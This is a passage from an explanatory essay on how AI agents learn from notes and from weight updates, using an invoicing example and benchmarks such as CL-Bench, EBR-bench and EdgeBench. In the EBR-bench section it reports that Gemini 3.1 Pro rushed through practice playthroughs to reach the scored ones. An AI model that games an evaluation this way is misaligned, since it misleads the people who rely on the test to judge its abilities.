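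*DyadMem* seems to suggest the opposite, since its models answered between 78.7 and 96.3 percent of questions correctly when the researchers gave them the right memories. The most likely reason is that a question draws attention to the fact it asks about. An agent asked how the museum wants its invoices would answer from the note, but an agent told to send out the April invoices has to recognize by itself that the note applies. When the models in *DyadMem* had to build and search their own memories, average accuracy dropped to 47.7 percent for open-weight models and 57.4 percent for proprietary ones, so for questions, most of the loss occurs before the model reads the retrieved memories.

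Because the museum's rule is so definite, the firm can set its invoicing software to reject any museum invoice that isn't in two parts, rather than rely on the agent's attention. This builds the remembered rule into a check, much as Mowshowitz would put the reason for an optimisation beside the code. It also creates another copy of the rule, which someone will have to update if the rule changes.

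### When the rule stops being true

In August the museum merges its two funds, and the accountant asks for a single invoice from now on. A system that only adds records now holds two contradictory emails about how to invoice the museum, and the search score doesn't depend on their dates. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) makes the general point that when a fact has changed several times, every version is equally relevant to the question, so ranking by relevance can't identify the latest.

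Stale records can be worse than none. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026), a newsletter issue sponsored by a company that sells agent memory, reports a test called TEPA in which the facts were completely reversed partway through. After the reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which never removes records, scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. An agent that used the newest record when records conflicted also scored 0.21, perhaps because that rule has no effect until a newer record arrives. A system that retired stale memories scored 0.95.

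A complete reversal is the worst case, and few offices change all their rules at once. Suppose that memory gives the right answer 95 percent of the time for facts that still hold and 21 percent of the time for those that have changed, and that an agent without memory is right 31 percent of the time on both. If a share r of the facts has changed, memory is the better choice as long as

0.95(1 − r) + 0.21r > 0.31

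which holds until about 86 percent of the facts are out of date. On average, then, a neglected memory still pays. The harm falls on the few facts that have changed, where the agent is confidently wrong and a colleague would have no reason to check. Bronsdon's own agent told him a supplier's approval was still pending a week after he had cleared it.

Overwriting an old rule can remove information the agent will need later. In October an auditor may ask why the July invoice came in two parts, and an agent whose notes contain only the new rule would call the July invoice a mistake. *PACMI* (2026) tested a system in which a model rewrote its memories in place. The system scored only 0.42 on questions about what had been true earlier, mostly because the earlier values had been overwritten. The paper's own method records where each memory came from and marks outdated ones as invalid. It made three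 errors on 300 questions, against 29 for the best competing method. The whole difference came from questions with an outdated premise, such as a request in September to chase the museum's "second invoice".

Rewriting stored facts too readily causes other damage. *AtomMem* (2026) compared revising a fact whenever new information about the same subject arrived with revising it only when the new information contradicted it. Revising only after a contradiction changed fewer facts and led to better answers.

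Records made under the old rule can also bring it back. From February to July, the agent may have logged each month that it sent the museum two invoices as usual. All six entries derive from one email, but a search program treats them as six more pieces of evidence for the old rule. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) measured this effect in four memory systems. The outdated answer returned in about 20 to 23 percent of cases when the systems had written six such derived records back into memory, and in none without those records.

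If the museum splits its funds again in November, the agent faces an even harder case, because the fact has returned to an earlier value. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven memory systems on facts that changed over time. They did worst on facts that had reverted in this way, with 47.3 percent accuracy, compared with about 61 percent for facts that never changed. Systems that added new records without replacing old ones lost the most accuracy overall.

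### Reviewing the notes offline

Developers mainly deal with false and outdated notes through a process they call dreaming. Between sessions, a model rereads the notes alongside the logs, corrects errors, merges duplicates and moves details out of the text that every session loads. Anthropic introduced dreaming for its Managed Agents in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). OpenAI also has a version, and according to Bronsdon, both companies followed Nous Research's Hermes Agent.

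Anthropic's best example again comes from Pokémon Red, where players have to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops them back onto the road they arrived by. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark and wrongly noted that it stood on the eastern side. On leaving the building, Claude recorded Mt. Moon as finished, and a few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude still trusted its note, so it concluded that it had walked too far west rather than that the note was wrong.

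With that note in place, Claude fell back onto the earlier road three times, retreated to a previous town and never reached the next city. Anthropic also ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared the notes with the session logs, found the error and rewrote the note. In the run that followed, it went straight back to the cave and reached the city. This is only one pair of runs, but the mechanism is fairly clear, because the logs contained the evidence Claude needed to see that the note was wrong.

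Dreaming is also limited to what the logs contain. If the museum's accountant tells the design firm's owner about the August change by phone, no log will contain it. Six months of invoices would support the old rule, so a review might well move it to the top of the index. The first sign of trouble would be a complaint from the museum, and somebody would have to pass it on to the agent.

The reviewer is also a language model, and models are poor at deciding what to discard. About four out of five deletions that the models in *DyadMem* proposed were wrong, and larger models were not consistently better. Keeping the logs and every earlier version of the notes is therefore safer. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the company's system for Managed Agents saves a permanent version of the notes with each change, so a person can trace an error and restore the earlier text.

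### Which failures a better model fixes

Bronsdon thinks getting information into memory is mostly solved and the remaining work is keeping it true. The 15 percent capture rate in *DyadMem* suggests the first claim is optimistic, at least for open-weight models. Still, better models have helped most with getting information into memory. Fable 5 chose its notes far more sensibly than Sonnet 3.7, and on a series of database questions, newer Claude models increasingly tested their guesses before recording them as rules. It is reasonable to expect further progress on clutter, vague wording and careless summaries. Agents will probably also get better at using relevant notes that they now read and then ignore, though that is less certain.

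A more intelligent model helps much less when a fact has changed without the system seeing it, or when two agents write to the same table. These problems call for the sort of upkeep that companies already give their databases. Ding and colleagues found that researchers concentrate more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or discarding it. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes that surveys agree on the least-solved problems, which are conflicting records, changes over time, selective forgetting and updates.

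Ding and colleagues want developers to specify certain details for each stored item, including who authorised it, where it applies, where it came from and whether anyone can undo its effects. The museum's rule could be stored with the accountant's name, the date, a link to the email and an instruction to confirm the arrangement every January. That yearly check would catch the change that came by phone, though somewhat late. These details matter more when the record is a permission, because an agent with a note that it may send invoices without approval could keep doing so long after the owner had changed her mind.

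A human bookkeeper might also send the museum the wrong invoice in August. She would probably not do it again after one complaint, but the firm's system may hold ten copies of the old rule, in a note, an index line, a wiki page, the invoicing software and six monthly entries. If each copy has a 95 percent chance of being right after the correction, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is only 60 percent. A system that records where each copy came from can look for all ten when the museum complains.

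## Whether systems with notes get better with practice

A fall in mistakes doesn't prove that an agent's notes are working. If the design firm's invoicing agent makes ten mistakes in January and four in June, the June orders may have been simpler, or the developer may have released a better model in April. An agent that gets 95 percent of invoices right every month may have known how to write invoices from the start and learned nothing about the firm.

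To find out, the owner could run a second copy of the agent on the same orders and wipe its memory after each one. Both copies use the same model and meet the same difficult orders, so any lasting difference between them comes from experience. Researchers call this difference gain:

gain = score with experience − the same system's score without it

Lorica recommends this comparison to companies and suggests they also track cost and how often a person has to step in. Gain can be negative, as in the TEPA test that Bronsdon reports, where the agent with append-only memory had a gain of −0.10 because of outdated records.

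Different tests use different scales, so researchers often divide the gain by the improvement that was still possible:

normalised gain = (with − without) / (maximum − without)

If the agent gets 88 percent of invoices right without its notes and 92 percent with them, it has gained 4 of a possible 12 points, or a third. A weaker agent that rises from 50 to 70 percent has gained 20 of a possible 50 points, or 40 percent. The weaker agent learned more, but the firm should still choose the stronger one because it makes 8 mistakes per hundred invoices instead of 30.

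### Six tasks with something to learn

Most tests of AI can't measure gain from experience, because their questions are unrelated. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) introduces CL-Bench, a test with six tasks that avoid this problem. The agent works in an unfamiliar codebase, monitors radio signals, studies disease outbreaks, queries a database, plays poker or predicts sales. Each task is a series of problems with a shared hidden pattern that a model could not know from its training. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to confirm that it was realistic and that experience ought to help.

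The database task is the closest to ordinary office work. An agent answers 40 questions about an apparently undocumented database of Amazon product reviews. One table is named "g2_reviews", a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. An agent that remembers the oddities can soon answer with far fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

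Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest was to leave the whole history in the context window and rely on in-context learning. Another gave the model a notepad to update at every turn. A system called Mem0 extracted memories automatically and loaded the ten most relevant, and one called ACE kept a playbook of lessons that it updated after each problem. The researchers also tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which compact long conversations. These are some of the results, averaged over the six tasks:

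| Model | How the system kept its experience | Available gain captured | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
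| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.20 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. That is roughly right, but the most striking contrast, between 25.4 percent for the best system and 8.6 percent for ACE, partly reflects a difference in models. ACE ran on GPT-5.4, with which the full history captured 20.1 percent. Mem0 did as well as the full history at the same price. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad scored slightly higher, though the margin is small enough to be chance. A safer conclusion is that extra machinery rarely helped and often did harm.

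The ACE result still fits poorly with Brandon Wilson's expectation that companies will pay for computation to make AI reliable. ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history and improved results less than half as much. But the full history works only while it fits in the context window. A few dozen problems fit, but a video editor's first six months would not, so an employer could not use this method for long.

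The notepad results show why gain needs to be read together with the final score. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad captured 18.2 percent of its available gain, but it finished only 3.5 percent of the way from GPT-5.4's score without any experience to a perfect score. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history got 22.3 percent of the way. The notepad version must have started from a lower level, so much of its gain only brought it up to where the full-history version started.

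A more capable model didn't necessarily learn more, either. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, captured 19.5 percent with its full history, which was less than Sonnet 4.6 did. Google's small Gemini 3 Flash captured 16.4 percent, much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cost about half as much.

### What the agents learned, and what they didn't

For Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, experience helped on three of the six tasks in the average: sales prediction, radio monitoring and the database. On the other three (poker, the codebase and the disease studies), scores were almost the same with and without experience. In the disease studies, agents seem to have mistaken chance correlations for real patterns.

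Even a large gain from memory can come from stored facts rather than improved skill. In the radio monitoring task, the agent has to report which channels are in use across a band of frequencies, but a transmitter may fall silent for many scans in a row. An agent that keeps a list of transmitters from earlier scans can still report a silent one, while a copy without memory has no way to detect it, however skilled it is at reading scans. The database task is similar, since an agent that has noted how the tables store prices needs no new skill to use that information.

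The agents gained very little in poker, which depends more on judging an opponent. This fits the view that notes convey facts better than skill, but six tasks are too few to establish it. The codebase result fits less well, because knowing where things are in a large program is mostly a matter of fact. Experience may add less there because an agent without memory can read the same files again.

Agents also struggled to unlearn. In the database task, Asawa and colleagues often saw a model form a wrong belief early and keep it even after feedback showed that its answers were wrong. To study this, they split each system's gain into the gain on the first problem after a change in the task, when only older knowledge could help, and the gain on later problems, when the agent had feedback from the new situation. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both gained almost nothing on the first problem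 after a change, though their experience helped while the task stayed the same. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad retained the most across changes but was slower to learn anything new.

### The database questions with newer models

In November 2026, Anthropic reported its own run of the database task. Every question began in a fresh session. After answering, the agent learned the correct answer and could write notes in a folder that later sessions could read. 박정환 (2026) gives the average scores in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. With memory, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 0.655 to 0.838, and the smaller Sonnet 5.5's rose from 0.644 to 0.833.

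If 1 is the highest possible score, Opus 5.5 captured

(0.838 − 0.655) / (1 − 0.655) ≈ 53%

of the available gain. At face value, a score of 0.655 means just over five queries per question, and 0.838 means about two and a half. An average can hide a few questions that went very badly, but most of what this task rewards is getting to the answer with less searching. That would lower a firm's bills more than its error rate.

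机器之心 describes large differences between the models' notes. Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses scattered across files. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to respond to a wrong answer by guessing the cause, testing the guess, and writing a rule for next time. Most of its entries also recorded how it knew the rule was right and which traps to avoid.

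Opus 5 reached about the same score with memory as its successor, Opus 5.5, but it gained more because it started lower, at 0.564. Opus 5.5 already handled more of the task without help, so its notes had less to add. A company that compared only the gains would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse at learning.

Instructions made a large difference, but in opposite directions for old and new models. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Lorica gives figures of 0.364 and 0.641 for what appears to be the same experiment. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did well when Anthropic told them only that a memory folder existed, but both lost most of the benefit of having notes when told to record only failures.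 A poor result with one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of what a model could learn with others, and a scaffold written for an older model may limit a newer one.

The 0.838 can't be compared directly with the earlier 25.4 percent, so the two figures don't show that learning from notes improved more than threefold within months. The 25.4 percent is a share of the available gain, averaged over six tasks, including three where hardly any system learned anything. The 0.838 is a raw score on a single task, on which Opus 5.5 would have scored 0.655 with no memory. The models and the way they kept their experience also differed. Anthropic's agents began every question with only their notes, while the best system of Asawa and colleagues had access to its whole history.

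The fairest available comparison is Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which captured 43.6 percent of the available gain on the database task in the original study. Opus 5.5's 53 percent is a moderate improvement on that. The improvement may be a little more impressive than those figures suggest, because starting each question in a new session is harder and closer to office work. But Anthropic was testing its own models in its own scaffold, and only on a task where this kind of memory had already worked well.

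### A board game, from July to October

The clearest record of change over time comes from Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives by playing cards. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, uses the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to know it from training, and because it takes long-term planning as well as good decisions from turn to turn. The test, EBR-bench, covers an opening segment that takes a person two to four hours. Agents played it 10 or 30 times and were encouraged to take notes. Only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted towards the result.

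GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier starting with their first playthroughs, but their results stayed roughly flat with more practice. One experienced person had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

The agents' main weakness was managing fatigue. A player's deck serves as health, time and resources. Each point of fatigue removes a card, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and got fewer than eight rounds, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles causing the fatigue.

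The agents also made poor use of their practice. The choice of starting deck can double the highest possible score, and practice playthroughs don't count, so a sensible player would try many decks. The agents mostly stuck to a few. Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended four practice playthroughs as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, and they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The problem was evidently more than bad note-taking, since good notes from someone else didn't help much either. Epoch AI later wrote a guide with a recommended deck and explicit steps, which had a larger effect. This suggests that a good deal depends on how explicit a note's instructions are, which is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the first guide.

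Those flat scores had no proper comparison group. Epoch AI later added one, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. On 27 July, it introduced runs of only two playthroughs, in which it told agents to score as high as they could immediately. It compared these with runs of ten, in which the first eight were practice. Each result is the better of two scored attempts, so luck helps both equally, and the difference between them measures the gain from practice.

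Epoch AI also replaced its single expert with a human baseline of 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks. Between mid-July and mid-August, they played the game through much the same text interface as the agents, for up to 60 hours at $30 an hour. Two dropped out early. Participants earned a 25 percent bonus for being "better than AI" if they scored 10, and double that bonus if they scored 15. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives.

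Human gain is harder to calculate because nobody can wipe a participant's memory. Epoch AI subtracted each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the last two. This could exaggerate how much people learned, since they knew the early games wouldn't count and might not have tried. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found no sign that anyone had held back in those games.

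Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI had hired, reviewed the original version of EBR-bench. It praised the test highly as a game but was more critical of it as a measure of learning. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, and the auditors thought the test's set-up made this worse. They proposed regular sessions for reorganising notes, many more playthroughs, and a warning before each compaction.

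Epoch AI rejected most of these ideas because it regards keeping notes in order and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure, though it accepts that models can probably do better than the test shows. This is reasonable for learning how a typical product behaves. But Wilson's claim is about what heavy scaffolds can achieve, and the auditors' version would have tested that better, so EBR-bench probably underestimates how well workarounds can perform.

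The timing of compaction had a surprisingly large effect. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software summarised its history at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier summary. Out of 21 objectives, those differences equal nearly three for GPT-5.5 and two and a half for Claude Fable 5, about as much as most models later gained from eight rounds of practice.

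### Astra, and the card that Epoch AI banned

In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than any earlier model. It had worked out how to exploit a card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Other models had played the card without using it to full effect. The best human participant had also used it, and doing so was legitimate, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than the discovery of "one weird trick". Epoch AI tested several other leading models with the card banned and found no significant change in their scores.

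Banning the card makes EBR-bench a better test of all-round skill but, in one respect, a worse model of a job. An employee who finds a shortcut that makes half the work unnecessary has learned something valuable, and few employers would forbid it. However, the version without the card is more informative about whether skill can be recorded in notes, because careful management of fatigue over a whole game is harder to write down than a single trick.

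By October, Epoch AI was measuring clear gains from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. In July, gains on the same measure had been close to zero or negative. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes. It now reports average performance above the median human participant's, with occasional results as good as the best participant's.

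A ranking by final score combines how well a model plays at first with how much it improves through practice. A model that achieves 14 objectives with or without practice would rank above one that goes from 6 to 11, although only the second has learned anything. If Astra was among the models that gained two or three objectives, practice explains only a small part of its lead over the models of July, and the rest came from playing better to begin with. Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives is better evidence of learning, but it comes from one experimental setting, and Epoch AI now repeats each run only five times.

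It is also unclear what kind of learning this was. Agents have to discover which 21 achievements count, so a note that a certain mission exists, and where to find it, could raise the score by one objective without any improvement in play. Dwarkesh Patel could accept that the whole gain came from such notes and still say that notes can't teach a skill like playing the saxophone. He would find it much harder to explain a fall in fatigue per round between early and late playthroughs.

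### Improving one piece of work over a day

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, reports much faster progress. The study gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 demanding tasks. Nineteen are professional jobs in finance, education, healthcare and law that would take an experienced person about three days. Agents can submit their work many times to a hidden scorer and get scores or comments back.

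Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best result so far follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the agent is approaching, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how abruptly the score improves. Progress is quick at first and then slows. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

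A curve of the best result so far can never fall, and it would rise even for an agent that guessed at random and forgot every attempt. The researchers therefore tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, dividing the same 12 hours in two ways. One continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. This is useful evidence that experience can help more than repeated attempts. But the continuous run kept its files as well as its lessons, so its lead may have come partly or entirely from continuing unfinished work rather than from getting better at the tasks.

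Zhu and colleagues compared generations of models on 18 tasks, chosen because every model's first attempt was similarly poor, averaging about 7 out of 100. They measured how much each model improved in two hours. This "learning speed" rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and a trend fitted to the leading models doubles about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best, though newer models didn't consistently submit more often.

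Within a week of each other, ByteDance reported that learning speed was doubling every three months and Epoch AI reported no sign that learning had improved in a year. Both can be right, because the agents carried different things forward. In EdgeBench, an agent keeps its work and receives detailed feedback on it, so a model that is better at interpreting error messages will improve faster, even if it remembers no more than its predecessor. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts over, and the agent keeps only the lessons from earlier ones. Models with similar first attempts may still differ in general abilities like interpreting errors, since a first attempt may not require the skills that matter for the tenth. ByteDance's trend also covers only seven months, and a score out of 100 can't keep doubling for long.

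For employers, what is missing is improvement from one piece of work to the next. An agent that spends 12 hours perfecting a financial model may start the next client's model having learned nothing from the first. Lorica makes this distinction in discussing Anthropic's experiments and Continual-ARC, another benchmark of whether agents improve through experience. A tested procedure in memory can make familiar tasks cheaper without making the agent better at unfamiliar ones. In one experiment Lorica describes, a small model's success rate on puzzles it had not seen rose from about 18 to 62 percent. However, the researchers had trained the model's weights, and part of the gain came from learning to operate the agent framework. In any of these benchmarks, a score can rise because the agent has learned to use the test's tools, even if it has not become better at the work.

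### From a few days to six months

These tests are short compared with a job. Eight practice playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take a person between 16 and 32 hours, less than a working week. The CL-Bench database has 40 questions. Patel's video editor needs about 130 working days, or roughly 1,000 hours, to become fully effective.

These short trials could understate or overstate how much agents improve with practice. A longer trial would give an agent more to learn from, and small gains on many kinds of task could add up to a large one. But it would also give the notes more time to fill with clutter and go out of date, as Sonnet 3.7's did in Pokémon Red. CL-Bench has only one database migration, while an office changes some rule every month. The limited direct evidence suggests that gains come early and then level off. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 playthroughs but stopped because the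 extra practice made hardly any difference.

Levelling off early would matter little for an agent that mainly needs facts. A new bookkeeper also learns most of the clients' billing rules in the first few weeks. It would matter far more for an editor, who is valued for judgement that keeps developing after the rules are familiar.

Agents may also improve less in a real job because they get less feedback. Anthropic's agents were told the correct answer after every database question, and EdgeBench agents could ask for a score at any time, subject to a short wait. The invoicing agent may hear nothing until the museum pays late, and even then the museum may not say why. Without quick correction, an agent doesn't know there is anything to investigate, so it can't complete the cycle that made Opus 5's notes so useful. People face the same difficulty, but they can ask a colleague. An employer who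 wants an agent to learn may have to arrange for someone to answer its questions.

Games and short sequences can therefore show that learning from notes is possible, which Epoch AI's results in July had put in doubt, but not how far it goes. After six months, the design firm could get a more relevant answer in an afternoon by giving the same batch of new orders to the agent with its notes, a copy with an empty folder, and a bookkeeper who started on the same day as the agent. The batch should include a few orders from clients whose rules had recently changed, because the copy with the empty folder might do better on those.

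## How close learning in the weights has come

The design firm could also include in that test a copy of the agent trained on six months of the firm's emails and invoices, so that it knows the clients without reading notes. For Brandon Wilson's claim to hold, workarounds have to make AI reliable before copies like this one work well. Developers can already train such a copy, but it is hard to change how it bills the museum without changing how it does everything else.

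### Small additions to a fixed model

A popular method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Suppose the weights in one layer of the network form a square table W with d rows and d columns. LoRA trains two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and the layer then uses

W + BA

in place of W. If d is 4,096 and r is 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin tables contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. A company can keep the addition in a small file and remove it if something goes wrong.

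A small addition can still do a lot of damage, because the layer applies it to every input. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After they taught a small model new facts, its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 percent with ordinary training and 71 percent with LoRA.

Lin's own method cut the loss to 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts just as well. The method requires a model with a built-in table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. The software finds the slots that the new text uses unusually often and trains only those, so a fact about the museum is stored in slots that other subjects rarely use. This should suit facts better than skills, because a skill such as sensing when an interview has begun to drag applies to interviews on every subject. The experiment covered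 only question answering, so it didn't test this.

Small additions are also cheaper to run than a full private copy, because customers still share most of the model's weights. For each token, the computer has to read the weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users who share them. A customer with a full set of private weights loses that saving, which is why Dwarkesh Patel put the penalty for a single user at over a hundredfold.

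*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a method that trains a soft prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A soft prompt is a series of numbers that the model processes as if it were text, though it doesn't correspond to any words. The researchers trained separate soft prompts from expert models in instruction following, science, code and mathematics, then placed them one after another in front of a fixed model's input. A soft prompt takes up room in the context window, as a written note does, but people can't read or correct it.

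### Turning what a model has read into what it knows

Another approach, distillation, trains one model to imitate another. In *Cortex* (2026), both are versions of the same model. The teacher has the museum's email in its context window, and the student has only the request for an invoice. Training adjusts the student's added weights until its next-token predictions are close to the teacher's, so it acts as if it had read the email. To limit forgetting, the software keeps questions from earlier rounds and mixes them into later training.

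The student can learn only what the teacher learns from the email. If the teacher has fifty of the podcast host's corrections in view and still drops hedges, the student will drop them too. Distillation therefore removes the need for rereading, but by itself it doesn't supply the tacit skill that Patel thinks notes can't convey.

The form of the training text also matters. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own study material from a new document and then trains on it. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares SEAL with simpler training, using questions about short passages as the test. Without training on a passage, the model answered 31.9 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.4 percent, while SEAL raised it to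 46.7 percent. A model that looked up the answers in the passages should do much better than any of these, which is a strong argument for keeping plain facts in the file.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights during use. Titans, a Google design from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that takes a training step as each stretch of text arrives. Leaving out a refinement that carries momentum from one step to the next, the update is

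M_new = (1 − α) M_old − η g

where M stands for the memory's weights, g is the gradient of its error on the current text, η is the size of the step and α is the share of old memory that fades. Surprising text produces a large error and so a large change, while text the memory could already predict changes it very little.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans model had only 760 million weights, tiny by current standards. After extra training for the task, it could still combine facts scattered through a million tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy. But each user needs a separate memory network, and in many systems of this type the changes last only for one session. Memory that is deleted after each session works like a very long context window, and the model can't build on what it learned in earlier sessions. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee,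 McLeish and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method between a long context window and lasting memory. The model pauses, goes over its recent context several times offline, stores the result in fast-changing weights and then clears its working memory.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, November 2025) extends the idea to most of the network. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, but the weights never change after training. Google's design, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at different intervals, perhaps one every few hundred tokens and another every hundred thousand. The fast blocks learn new information quickly, while the slow ones retain lasting knowledge.

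The most impressive test involved Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that were not in the models' training data. An ordinary model that learned one and then the other in its context window lost most of its gains. A version of Hope with three update speeds translated nearly as well as when it had learned only one language. For tests of this kind, the researchers converted an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights to Hope. The largest model they had built as Hope from the start had 1.3 billion. Almost all of Hope's weights can change in every session, so serving it to many separate users would be even harder than serving Titans. Forgetting can also return whenever the fast and slow blocks update at the same time.

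### Google's sleep phase

On 27 October 2026, Google Research announced a remedy for that last problem in *The sleep framework*. The research behind it, *Language Models Need Sleep*, appeared in June 2026, following an earlier version made public in September 2025.

During a sleep, the model takes in little or no new material. It first activates spare weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned, before new experience overwrites it. Then it "dreams" by writing practice material for itself. (Anthropic and OpenAI sell a different kind of dreaming, which rewrites notes.) The software trains a temporary copy of the model on each promising dream and rewards the dream if the copy then does better on a test.

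On the questions about passages, the full method reached 48.9 percent, slightly above SEAL. Without dreaming it reached 35.7 percent, so most of the improvement over 31.9 percent came from the practice the model wrote for itself, not from moving knowledge between blocks. This is a problem for office use because the rewards for dreaming depend on a test, and a design firm, for example, has no test of how to invoice its clients. The other results are also small in scale. A success rate of 80 percent on abstract puzzles was based on eight puzzles, after the researchers had removed those that were too hard for the small model they used. None of the models they trained had more than about 8 billion weights.

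Google Research still described deployed language models as "largely static" in the announcement. Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and less than a month of the year remains. Google's description counts against his prediction, though a laboratory could have a better system it has not made public.

### No method handles every kind of change

How these approaches compare depends heavily on what the model has to learn. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B under the same rules. Some rewrote the model's instructions, some compressed its context, and others changed its weights through distillation or online reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own latest attempts.

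In one experiment, the model received 500 examples of tool use, then 500 of financial questions, then 500 of biology. GEPA, a method that keeps rewriting the model's instructions, improved results on the financial questions by almost 40 percent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. The model learned little with the compression methods. SDFT, a distillation method in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

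SDFT did badly when facts changed. The researchers took monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and taught the model the facts that had changed, such as a new holder of an office. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. On a scale where 1 is perfect, SDFT's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Its teacher's outputs still reflected the old version of each changed fact, and training the model to match both the teacher and the new data corrupted facts that hadn't changed. An online reinforcement learning method, GRPO, averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model and didn't learn new facts at the expense of unchanged ones.

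The ranking changed again when the model predicted from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. That outcome depends so much on luck that GRPO often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer, and its accuracy fell. SDFT reached about 62 percent accuracy on later years, although few later years were left to test by then.

An employer needs both kinds of learning. A bookkeeping agent should keep its general skill while it drops the museum's old rule in August, and a method that helps with one tends to interfere with the other. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Even if he is right, a model that forgot nothing would still have to work out which of its beliefs were out of date.

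The researchers conclude that rewriting prompts is not enough in most of these settings. The test setup weakens this as evidence against workarounds. The prompt methods had to fit everything into one set of instructions or one playbook, with no dated records to search, and Qwen3-8B is a small model, run without extended reasoning. Both prompting and training helped in the test most like office work, a chain of linked actions in a Gmail-style app. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger agent's successful runs raised its success from zero to 40 percent, but only to 6.7 percent on ten-step chains.

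### Fast notes and slow weights

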